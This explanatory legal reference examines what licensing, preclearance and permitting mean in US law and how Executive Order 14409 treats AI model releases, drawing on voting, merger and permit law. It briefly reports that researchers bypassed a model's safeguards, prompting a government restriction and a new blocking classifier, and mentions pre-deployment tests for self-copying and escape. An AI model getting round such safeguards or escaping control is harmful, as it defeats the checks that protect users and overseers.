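# Licensing, preclearance and permitting of AI model releases: what the terms mean in law

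## Background: how a government can control the release of an AI model

A government can intervene before or after an AI model is released. It can forbid a developer to release the model until an official agrees, or it can allow the release and then sue, fine, prosecute or order a withdrawal if something goes wrong. Licensing, preclearance and permitting refer to the first approach. They became a practical matter for AI in the United States on June 2, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and declined to authorize any such mandatory requirement in its section on the most capable models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license for any export of two models it had already launched. The law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

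### Frontier models and the two ways of releasing them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so GPT-4, the standard example in 2023, would no longer qualify. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they often base it on the computing power used in training, since a developer knows that number before anyone has tested what the model can do. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide, through a classified benchmarking process, how strong a model's hacking abilities must be to make it a "covered frontier model". The order itself doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so a developer has to ask whether its next model qualifies.

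A developer can release a model, meaning make it available to others, in two ways. It can offer hosted access, in which the model stays on servers the developer owns or rents and users send requests and get answers over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines.

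A company that hosts its own AI model can switch it off or change its safeguards after release, because every request passes through machines the company controls. Anthropic did both after receiving a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which prompted the directive. Over the next two weeks or so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier stops it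 in over 99% of cases.

Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can no longer fully control its use. An order to withdraw the model would bind the developer and perhaps the main download sites, but people who already had a copy could keep using it, and could run it without the developer's classifiers. This is probably the best practical reason for requiring approval before release, though it is much weaker for hosted models.

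The instruments that US officials have used so far fit models that developers host themselves better than models released openly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Biden years, explains that the export regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has released to the public without restrictions on redistribution. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, describes the review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 as one for models whose developers keep their code private.

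A developer can also release a model to some users and not others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 series in June with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A rule about "release" therefore has to specify which step triggers it. Order 14409 sets a voluntary window of up to 30 days for government access before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public can use it.

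### Permission beforehand and liability afterwards

Senator Lindsey Graham illustrated the difference with two examples at a Senate hearing on AI on May 16, 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without first getting a license from a commission, whereas a person who falls because a ladder breaks can sue the company that made it.

Under a nuclear-style rule, releasing a model without permission is an offense even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer has to satisfy the official before release, so safe models are delayed too. Under a ladder-style rule, the release is lawful, and a victim or a prosecutor has to show afterwards that the developer did something wrong and that harm followed. This places little burden on harmless products, but it depends on someone being able to trace the harm and the company being able to pay for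 it. If an unknown group used a downloaded model in a cyberattack on a power grid, the harm would be hard to trace and hard for the company to pay for.

Approval in advance has its own weakness, because testers miss things. Anthropic reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside organizations had joined its own staff in attacking Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The government imposed its restriction three days after the model came out. Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious, on the grounds that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. Whichever side is right about the danger, the testing had not settled the matter, and a government that relied only on approval before release would have had no way to respond.

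The two kinds of control can be combined. Graham wanted an agency that could revoke licenses as well as issue them, so its control would continue after a model's release. Under Order 14409, the Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is purely after-the-fact enforcement aimed at users.

### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

Whether an official may demand a license depends on the source of the official's power. US federal law has three main sources below the Constitution.

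A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. A regulation binds companies as law, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its power under the statute. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and most orders bind agencies but not private companies.

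A statute prevails over a regulation or an executive order. A regulation in force normally binds even the agency that wrote it until the agency changes it by the proper procedure, so a president can order an agency to start rewriting a rule but usually cannot revoke the rule directly. An executive order is the easiest of the three to undo, because the president who issued it or a successor can revoke it quickly.

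The last federal attempt to monitor frontier models shows how statutes, executive orders and agency action work together. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests. An order alone could not have imposed that duty on private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, and apparently on the section that lets the president collect information for national defense. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded the order with one of his own, which ended the instruction to Commerce but did not change the statute.

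Order 14409 has the same standing. Trump included the usual provisions that it does not impair any authority the law grants an agency and that it gives nobody a right to enforce in court. California, New York and Illinois have their own statutes on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A president cannot displace state laws like these just by instructing agencies, though Congress can do so by statute.

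*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's order was still in force, examined how much licensing a president could set up without Congress. It concluded that a comprehensive regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but it listed statutes and regulations that might do parts of the job, with the Defense Production Act and export controls at the top. It rated new uses of export controls on AI as likely in the near future and mentioned the "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company that a particular export needs a license. The department used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026.

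### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI models predates the current dispute. Its best-known early advocate was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later revoke the license. He also proposed audits by independent experts and a set of safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Later in the hearing he narrowed the licensing proposal considerably, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not call for a licensing agency. He had in mind a later period, when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with something like the full range of human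 abilities.

Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the industry, also wanted review before wide deployment. He proposed a process modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which the developer makes a case that the benefits outweigh the harms and qualified outsiders check it. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She argued that the law should regulate uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the underlying technology, and rely on existing regulators. When Graham pressed her, she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Hirono, who was sympathetic, said she could not imagine what a licensing scheme for something so vast would look like.

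On September 8, 2023, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the subcommittee that had held the hearing, proposed a framework for regulating AI. In the outline from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Victims could sue, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from suits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The senators also called for export controls on advanced models, aimed at China, Russia and other adversaries.

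The outline does not spell out whether the body would approve each model or only the company behind it. Its heading refers to licensing, but the sentence beneath it requires companies to "register". Altman's version had the same ambiguity, with a license for the "effort" and separate tests for the model. The difference matters because a developer with a company license can launch its next model without asking again, whereas under model licensing it must apply each time.

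The opposing, older position, often called permissionless innovation, is that people should be free to build and sell new things by default, and that the law should step in when a harm appears. Its defenders argue that officials cannot foresee what a new technology will be good for, that delay also harms people, and that large firms can afford an approval process that would put a small rival out of business. Blumenthal and Hawley shared some version of the last worry, since they asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing its overseer. By 2025 opinion in Washington had shifted toward permissionless innovation, and so had Altman's. He told senators that May that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. The Trump administration took the same line when it announced Order 14409. In the fact sheet *President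 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House contrasted its partnership with industry with what it called Biden's "top-down" approach.

### April to December 2026

Anthropic says it began working with the government on what became Order 14409 about ten weeks before June 30, or in late April. A first version of the order fell through in May after companies complained of overregulation. An early outline had asked for 90 days of access to new models before public release, according to Defense One (2026), compared with 30 in the final text. Trump signed the order on June 2. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and shut them off on June 12. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to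 its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. News came on July 7 that GPT-5.6 could launch on July 9. The White House says it finalized its voluntary review framework on August 1, but three days later it had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the document. By December 4 Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, one of which, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

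An advocacy group and a White House official have described the same events in opposite terms. The group, ARI, wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the administration had created a de facto licensing scheme. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, the official disputed it, replying that "no such permission is required or granted". Judging between them requires knowing what licensing, preclearance and permitting mean in law. Another question is what a government achieves by excluding them if a company can still end up waiting for an official's go-ahead. Other industries have needed approval before sale for decades, which raises the question of how far an AI model resembles a drug, an aircraft, a reactor or a car.

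## What counts as a license, a permit or a preclearance

In section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, President Trump declined to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing a new AI model or making it available. The order does not define licensing, preclearance or permitting, though it uses the US Code's definition of "National Security Systems". When the Congressional Research Service told Congress in July 2026 that the order stopped short of formal licensing or requiring preclearance, it did not define those terms either.

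Anyone applying the clause will therefore look at how other federal law uses these terms. Lawyers usually presume that each word in a list adds meaning. That presumption is weak here, because drafters also list synonyms to close loopholes, and federal law treats a permit as a kind of license. "Preclearance" comes from voting law and works differently from both.

### Licenses and permits

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules, decide cases and grant permissions. Its definition of a license, at 5 U.S.C. 551(8), covers any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A permission that an agency calls a certificate is therefore still subject to the Act's rules on licenses. The list is probably not complete, because the definition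 opens with "includes", whereas the Act's definitions of "agency" and "rule" open with "means".

The words "other form of permission" widen the list, but they probably also narrow it by implying that a registration counts only if it permits something. If a company only has to send its name and address to an agency that cannot turn it away, the agency has not permitted anything, whatever the form is called.

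"Licensing", defined at 551(9), covers the agency process for granting, renewing, denying, suspending, revoking or amending a license, or attaching conditions to it. So an agency that approved an AI model in March and restricted it in June would be engaged in licensing both times.

The Act also defines "sanction" to include requiring a license, and under section 558(b) an agency may impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction delegated to it and as the law authorizes. An agency that required AI developers to get a license would therefore have to point to a law giving it that power, even if Trump had never written section 3(c).

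These definitions apply to the Act's own procedural rules ("for the purpose of this subchapter"), so they do not control what the terms mean in an executive order. They are still the natural starting point, because Order 14409 instructs agencies that work under the Act every day.

The Act mentions permits only that once, so the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had to supply its own working definition when it studied them. ACUS's *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) defines a permit as an agency's "statutorily authorized, discretionary, judicially reviewable granting of permission" to do what a statute otherwise prohibits. Permission that meets this definition is a permit whatever it is called, so a "conditional exemption" can qualify.

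ACUS built on *The Permit Power Revisited*, in which the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) split the definition into six elements: a statute delegates the power, an administrative agency holds it, the agency has discretion, a court can review the decision, the agency affirmatively grants permission, and the act is otherwise illegal. They were partly answering the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who two decades earlier had attacked the practice of banning an activity by statute and letting an agency lift the ban on terms it chooses. Epstein called this an "enormous power in the state", and Biber and Ruhl accept that description in the abstract of their original 2014 article of the same title.

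Permits vary a lot in how much they require. With a specific permit, the applicant submits a file, the agency reviews that case, and the activity stays illegal until the agency approves it. With a general permit, the agency approves a category of activity in advance, and anyone who fits the category can go ahead. A general permit for AI might allow the release of any model that scores below a set level on a hacking test. Nobody would have to apply, though the agency could later withdraw the permit or add conditions.

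Many permits fall in between. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a notice-of-intent system, a company tells the agency its plans and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. Some of the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits for filling wetlands are stricter. ACUS notes that the builder may have to send detailed plans and wait for direct authorization, even though the permit covers a general category.

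ACUS recommends specific permits where an activity's effects are large, where they vary a lot from case to case, and where the agency needs detailed information. If frontier models are as dangerous as the advocates of licensing fear, they fit that description. Biber and Ruhl give two reasons for the common worry that permits put small rivals at a disadvantage: much of the expense of a permit is fixed, and a firm that already has one will find renewal easier.

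### What the law owes an applicant

When someone applies for a license that the law requires, section 558(c) of the Act requires the agency to complete its proceedings and decide "within a reasonable time", according to the National Archives text. The section sets no number of days and does not automatically approve an application if the agency fails to decide. Because the Act counts a failure to act as a form of agency action, an applicant can challenge a delay in court, but such lawsuits are also slow.

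Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license, it must also give the license holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so, and a chance to show compliance or achieve it. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance* applies this requirement to federal explosives licenses and gives the holder 15 days to respond to the notice.

Congress let agencies act without warning when a violation is willful or when public health, interest or safety requires it. The safety exception would probably cover most situations in which an agency wanted to pull a frontier model quickly, such as when it had evidence that the model was helping people break into hospital networks, so a licensed AI developer could not rely on getting a warning.

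A holder who applies for renewal on time also keeps the old license until the agency makes a final decision, if the license covers "an activity of a continuing nature". Hosting a model for customers looks like a continuing activity, but publishing a model's weights happens once, so this rule would give developers of open models little protection.

All of this depends on there being a license. A developer that holds back a model because an official asked it to has no application on file and no license, so section 558(c) does not protect it.

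### "Permitting" in infrastructure law

In Washington, "permitting" often refers to the approvals needed to build things. A 2015 law to coordinate federal decisions on big construction projects defines "authorization" as "any license, permit, approval, finding, determination, or other administrative decision" that an agency issues and that federal law requires or authorizes for siting, building or starting to operate a covered project (42 U.S.C. 4370m). Since 2021, the definition has also included consultations between agencies, according to the amendment notes on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

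This definition is broader than the one in the Administrative Procedure Act. A wildlife agency's finding about a river is not a license in the ordinary sense, but it is an "authorization" under this definition if a project can't start without it. The definition suggests how a legislature could word an exclusion to cover every official decision that might delay a model release.

In 2022, Congress added artificial intelligence to the sectors that can have covered projects under the infrastructure law. The law covers the construction of infrastructure for AI, typically a project that needs federal environmental review and an investment of more than $200 million. A large data center could qualify, but the release of a model trained there could not. Politicians who promise faster permitting for AI are usually talking about buildings and power lines, and they may hold any view on whether models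 should need approval.

### Preclearance in voting law

"Preclearance" got its legal meaning from section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Certain states and counties, most of them in the South, were inventing new ways to keep Black citizens from voting as fast as courts struck down the old ones. To stop this, Congress barred them from putting any change to their election rules into effect, even a new location for a polling place, until the federal government or a federal court had reviewed it. Section 5 was originally set to last five years, and Congress renewed it four times.

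A state could seek approval for the change from a special three-judge court in Washington, D.C., or from the Attorney General. Well over 99 percent of changes went to the Attorney General, according to the Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act*. The state had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or abridging the right to vote because of race, color or membership in a language minority group. Because the burden of proof was on the state, if the evidence left the Attorney General unsure, that alone was enough reason to object, although the department usually asked for more information first, according to the Department of Justice's *The Shelby County Decision*.

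The Attorney General had 60 days. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Georgia v. United States* (1973), a case reproduced on FindLaw about a plan that Georgia had submitted in November 1971. The detailed mechanics are in eCFR's *Procedures for the Administration of Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act* (1987), the Justice Department's own regulation:

- The count starts the day after the department receives the submission and ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the sixtieth day, or on the next business day if that is a weekend or holiday.
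- If the department asks in writing for missing information, a new 60-day period begins when the answer arrives. A further request does not restart the clock again.
- If the department says nothing by the end of the period, and the submission was complete, its silence "constitutes preclearance".

So a state could obtain preclearance without any official ever having said yes. In general terms, preclearance is review by an authority that must end, by decision or by lapse of time, before a planned act may take effect. (The Food and Drug Administration "clears" some medical devices, which is a separate use of a similar word.)

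The Attorney General objected to only about one percent of submitted changes. That rate doesn't capture section 5's full effect, because a state that expected an objection could drop its plan before submitting it. A change made without preclearance was legally unenforceable, the Attorney General or affected citizens could sue to stop it, and courts sometimes voided elections held under unreviewed rules. Even after a change was precleared, someone could still challenge it in court under another law.

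On June 25, 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places section 5 covered, but did not rule on section 5 itself. The states and counties covered by the formula no longer need preclearance, which leaves almost no places subject to it. A court can still impose preclearance on a particular place under section 3(c) of the Voting Rights Act, and the regulation had not been repealed as of July 2026.

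AI policy borrows only the preclearance procedure from voting law. Section 5 applied to governments (and to political parties when they ran public elections), so it is no precedent for making a private company seek approval, and *Shelby County* does not settle whether the government may do so.

### A four-part test for prior approval

The definitions overlap enough to give a test for prior approval in general. A rule requires prior approval if all of these are true:

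1. The law forbids the act by default.
2. Whoever wants to act has to apply to an official, or submit the plan for review.
3. The ban lasts until the official says yes, or until the official lets a deadline for saying no go by.
4. Going ahead anyway brings a penalty, or a court order that stops or undoes the act.

This test is this reference's own synthesis, and no statute or court lays it down. It deliberately departs from Biber and Ruhl's in a few places. They require an affirmative grant of permission, which seems to exclude a voting change that took effect because the Attorney General stayed silent. But the Justice Department's definition of preclearance covers such a change, and Order 14409 names preclearance. They also require that a court be able to review the decision. That makes sense for describing lawful permits in the United States, but here it would mean that a government could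 keep its AI licenses from counting as licenses by barring judicial review.

The test is narrower than theirs in one respect, because it requires the developer to apply and so excludes general permits. A developer who can release a model without asking anybody is not waiting for approval in any useful sense. A general permit is still a permit under their definition, and an agency permit is a license under the Administrative Procedure Act.

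The test also ignores how often officials say no. An agency that approves 99 percent of applications still runs a system of prior approval.

### Hard cases

The reporting duty under Biden's Executive Order 14110 required notification, not prior approval. The Commerce Department was imposing it by January 29, 2024, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. A developer that failed to report would have broken the rule, but it could still lawfully release its model, and the rule gave the department no power to stop it.

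A waiting period is harder to classify. The best-known one in US law comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, an antitrust law that covers large mergers. For 2026, it generally starts to apply to deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees, and Interlocking Directorates* (2026). The companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. According to the FTC, they may not close the deal until the period ends or the government cuts it short.

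Congress adopted the rule because enforcers had complained that breaking up a completed merger was like "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Publishing model weights raises much the same worry, and is if anything harder to undo than a merger.

The merger rule bans companies from completing a deal by default, requires a submission and penalizes those that close too early. The statute, as printed in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*, sets a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $53,088 by early 2026. The agencies can also extend the waiting period by demanding more documents, known as a second request, which keeps the deal on hold until 30 days after the companies have complied.

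The agencies can't refuse a merger under this statute. Once the time is up, the ban ends even if the agencies think the merger is illegal, and an agency that wants to keep the merger from closing has to persuade a federal judge. Under section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, by contrast, the Attorney General's objection was enough to keep the ban in place, and the state had to go to court.

This is why a waiting period narrowly fails the test. Preclearance probably implies that someone can withhold clearance. Merger review would count under a looser definition, which covers any review that has to end before the act takes effect, and a developer would have a reasonable argument for reading section 3(c) of Order 14409 that way. The difference has no practical effect in most merger cases, because 92 percent of reported deals prompt no investigation.

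A waiting period can involve a lot of paperwork, even when the regulator can't refuse a release and nobody objects. In merger review, for example, the FTC estimated in 2024 that its new form would take an average of 68 hours to prepare, up from 37. A federal court struck the form down in February 2026 because the agency hadn't shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, and the FTC has appealed.

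Registration is effectively a license if the agency may refuse to register a developer or a model and releasing an unregistered model is illegal. If the agency must record every complete form it receives, registration is only a type of notification, even if the agency issues a registration number.

Under self-certification, which is how the United States regulates new cars, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the government checks later. The law may well forbid selling the product without the declaration, and a false one can cost the maker a lot of money. But the maker signs the declaration itself, so it doesn't need an official's approval before selling.

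Some proposals would require testing before release without giving anyone a veto. The Congressional Research Service cites the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. If a law required a developer to run a set of tests and send the results to an agency, but then let it release the model whatever the results showed, that would not be prior approval, because no official could block the release.

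It matters who runs the tests, though. If only a government laboratory may run them, and it has a six-month queue or never schedules the model, the developer can't release the model until officials cooperate. The laboratory then has a veto in practice, even though the law doesn't grant one. A drafter could avoid this by letting the developer use another tester, or by giving the laboratory a deadline after which the duty lapses.

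A law might also forbid release until an independent private auditor has passed the model. To the developer this is like a license, because the auditor can refuse. But the auditor is not a government official, and the Administrative Procedure Act defines an agency as an authority of the US government, while section 3(c) refers to "governmental" requirements. So a private audit does not count as a license, permit or preclearance as long as the auditor really makes the decision. If the government has to accept the audit before release, the government is approving the model and the audit is part of the application. Cases in between, where the government chooses the auditors and sets the standard for passing, are hard to classify.

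Under a power to stop a release, the developer may release a model without asking permission, and an official who finds a specific danger can then order the developer to stop. The release was lawful until the order arrived, so this isn't prior approval, even if the order comes within an hour of the release.

Some of these rules amount to prior approval when a legislature combines them. For example, neither a 30-day waiting period nor a power to stop releases is prior approval by itself. But if an official can use that power during the 30 days, without going to court or finding a specific danger, the developer has to submit its model and wait to see whether the official objects. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act works the same way, with a longer waiting period. A bill that combined the two rules like this would meet all four parts of the test, even though its sponsors could truthfully say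 that it contained no licensing requirement.

### One release under each rule

Suppose a developer has a model ready to release on Monday, March 1, 2027. The developer submits whatever the law requires that day, and the law does not let it submit before the model is finished.

Under notification, self-certification, automatic registration or a stop power, the developer can release on March 1. If the law requires 21 days of testing and the tests start on March 1, the developer can release on March 22, even if the results are bad. If the law requires a private audit and the developer passes it after six weeks, the release date moves to April 12.

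Under a waiting period modeled on the merger rule, the thirtieth day after receipt is March 31, so the developer can release the model on April 1. Under preclearance modeled on section 5, the sixtieth day is April 30, so the developer can release the model on May 1 if the official stays silent through that day. If the official clears the model on March 20, the developer can release it that day.

Requests for information delay these dates considerably. If the official asks a long list of questions on March 30 and the developer needs until May 10 to answer them in full, the waiting period runs for another 30 days, to June 9. The developer can then release the model on June 10 unless a court has blocked the release. The preclearance period starts again from the beginning and runs for 60 days, to July 9, so the developer could release on July 10 if the official didn't respond. An objection on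 July 9 would keep the model off the market indefinitely.

Under an ordinary license, a developer can't calculate its release date in advance. The agency has to decide within a reasonable time, and the developer can release the model on the day the agency approves it. Because a model can lose its lead within weeks, a developer might well accept a stricter reviewer in exchange for a deadline.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about unfinished models. If the developer could submit a nearly final version in January, a 30-day wait would delay the release only slightly or not at all. A law that sets the length of a review also has to specify how finished a model must be before the review can start.

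| Rule | Forbidden by default? | Must apply or submit? | Can an official keep the ban in place? | Penalty for going ahead anyway? | Prior approval? | Earliest release if ready March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License or specific permit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The day the agency approves |
| Preclearance, 60 days | Yes | Yes | Yes, by objecting in time | Yes | Yes | May 1, or sooner if cleared |
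| Registration the agency can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The day the agency registers it |
| Waiting period, 30 days | Yes | Yes | No, only a court can | Yes | No, but close | April 1 |
| General permit | Yes, but the permit already lifts the ban | No | Only by withdrawing or narrowing the permit | Yes, outside its terms | No | March 1 |
| Automatic registration | Until the developer files | Filing only | No | Yes | No | March 1 |
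| Notification | No | Report only | No | Only for failing to report | No | March 1 |
| Self-certification | Until the maker signs | No | No | Yes | No | March 1 |
| Mandatory testing without a veto, 21 days | Until the tests end | Results only | No, unless officials control the testing | Yes | No | March 22 |
| Private audit, six weeks | Until the auditor passes the model | Yes, to the auditor | No, unless the government must accept the audit | Yes | Usually no | April 12 |
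| Power to stop a release | No | No | No ban exists until an official orders one | Only for defying the order | No | March 1 |

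## What Executive Order 14409 excludes and what it leaves open

The review of frontier models in section 3 of Executive Order 14409 meets none of the four parts of the test for prior approval. A developer can release a model without submitting it, nobody can use the section to keep the model off the market, and a developer that skips the review breaks no law. Section 3(c), in which President Trump declined to authorize licensing, therefore does not limit the rest of the section. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, has described the clause as a ban on licensing, but its wording does not support that reading.

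### The benchmark and the 30-day window

Trump assigned two tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to complete both.

One task under the order was to build classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and White House officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but it leaves open who decides whether a particular model meets it. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) assumes that the director also makes the final decision on individual models, which is probably what the drafters meant.

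Because the criteria are secret, the public gets no draft to comment on, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In a post that appears in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks wrote that officials had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not incremental updates. The order does not contain this limit, so the limit applies only if the NSA director adopts it.

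The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

The 30-day period of government access ends at the release to "trusted partners", which the order doesn't define, not at the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to some banks and utilities on March 1, 2027, and to everyone else on April 1. Government access could begin on January 30, 61 days before the public launch. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* makes the same point about the practical delay. But the access period delays the launch only if the model would otherwise have been ready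 sooner. In MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks argues that developers can take part without delaying releases, which is plausible if the government tests the model while the company finishes its own testing.

Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, or for agreeing on the partners. A cautious developer might wait for both, though section 3 does not require it to.

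The order also doesn't specify what officials should do with their access. An article in The Strategist pointed out that it uses no verb such as "review" or "vet" to describe what happens during the 30 days. If officials find something alarming, they can tell the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the power to say no, which officials lack here, is what normally separates oversight from observation.

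### Section 3(c), phrase by phrase

The words "Nothing in this section" limit the clause to section 3. The White House dropped "in this section" from its fact sheet, which makes the clause look broader. The difference is small within the order. Section 2 is mostly about defending government networks and section 4 is about prosecuting hackers, so neither could plausibly authorize a licensing scheme for models. The limit matters more for powers that come from outside the order, because an agency that already has a licensing power under a statute doesn't need section 3.

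The words "construed to authorize" make this a non-authorization clause, which means nobody may read section 3 as granting a licensing power. A prohibition clause, such as "No agency may require a license to release an AI model", would stop agencies from using such a power whatever its source. Suppose a homeowner leaves a house sitter a note that ends "nothing in this note allows you to use the car". The sitter can't rely on the note to take the car. But if the homeowner's brother owns the car and lent it to the sitter last week, the note doesn't cancel the loan.

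The clause also refers to "the creation of" a requirement. An agency applying an existing license requirement could argue that it has not created one.

The word "mandatory" means the clause does not cover voluntary review, including the framework itself. The order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and Arnold & Porter think this leaves agencies room to offer incentives. For example, an agency might favor participants when awarding contracts. The government would call the program voluntary because a company could still release its model without taking part. Under the clause's wording, the government would probably be right, even if the company felt it had no real choice.

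The clause covers only "governmental" requirements, so it doesn't apply when an insurer or a bank refuses to deal with a model until an outside auditor has tested it. A state that adopted a license would not contradict the clause either. Although "governmental" is broader than "federal", section 3 gives instructions only to federal officials and could never have authorized a state license.

"Licensing, preclearance, or permitting" covers the usual names for prior approval, but the clause doesn't mention other burdens that can come before a release, such as notification, compulsory testing or a waiting period (unless that counts as preclearance). The section still gives agencies no basis for imposing those duties, because the framework it sets up is voluntary.

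The phrase "development, publication, release, or distribution" covers much more than a public launch. Because it includes "development", section 3 can't support requiring a license to start a large training run. "Publication" most naturally describes posting a model's weights. The list doesn't include use, so the clause wouldn't cover a rule that hospitals need approval before using an AI model for diagnosis.

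"New AI models, including frontier models" extends the clause to models well below the NSA's threshold. But "new" could mean models that nobody has released yet, models released after the order, or just recent ones. The first meaning probably fits best, since development and release are what happens to a model before or when it reaches users. On that reading, the clause does not cover a demand that a developer get permission to keep offering a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been public for three days when the Commerce Department restricted it, so it was new in the second and third senses but not in the first. (The White House left "new" out of its fact sheet too.)

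### How section 5 limits the clause

Section 5(a), a standard provision, bars reading the order to "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to an agency, so if a statute lets the Commerce Department require export licenses, the department keeps that power. Under section 5(c), also standard, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

Suppose CISA announced that developers needed its approval to release any covered frontier model, and cited section 3. A developer would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that no law gave CISA this power. It couldn't win by showing that CISA had violated section 3(c). That clause would help a little, because it would stop CISA from relying on the order, but the developer would have a strong case without it. If the Commerce Department imposed the same requirement and cited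 an export statute, the clause would be almost no help, and the case would depend on the statute's wording.

### The draft Trump refused to sign

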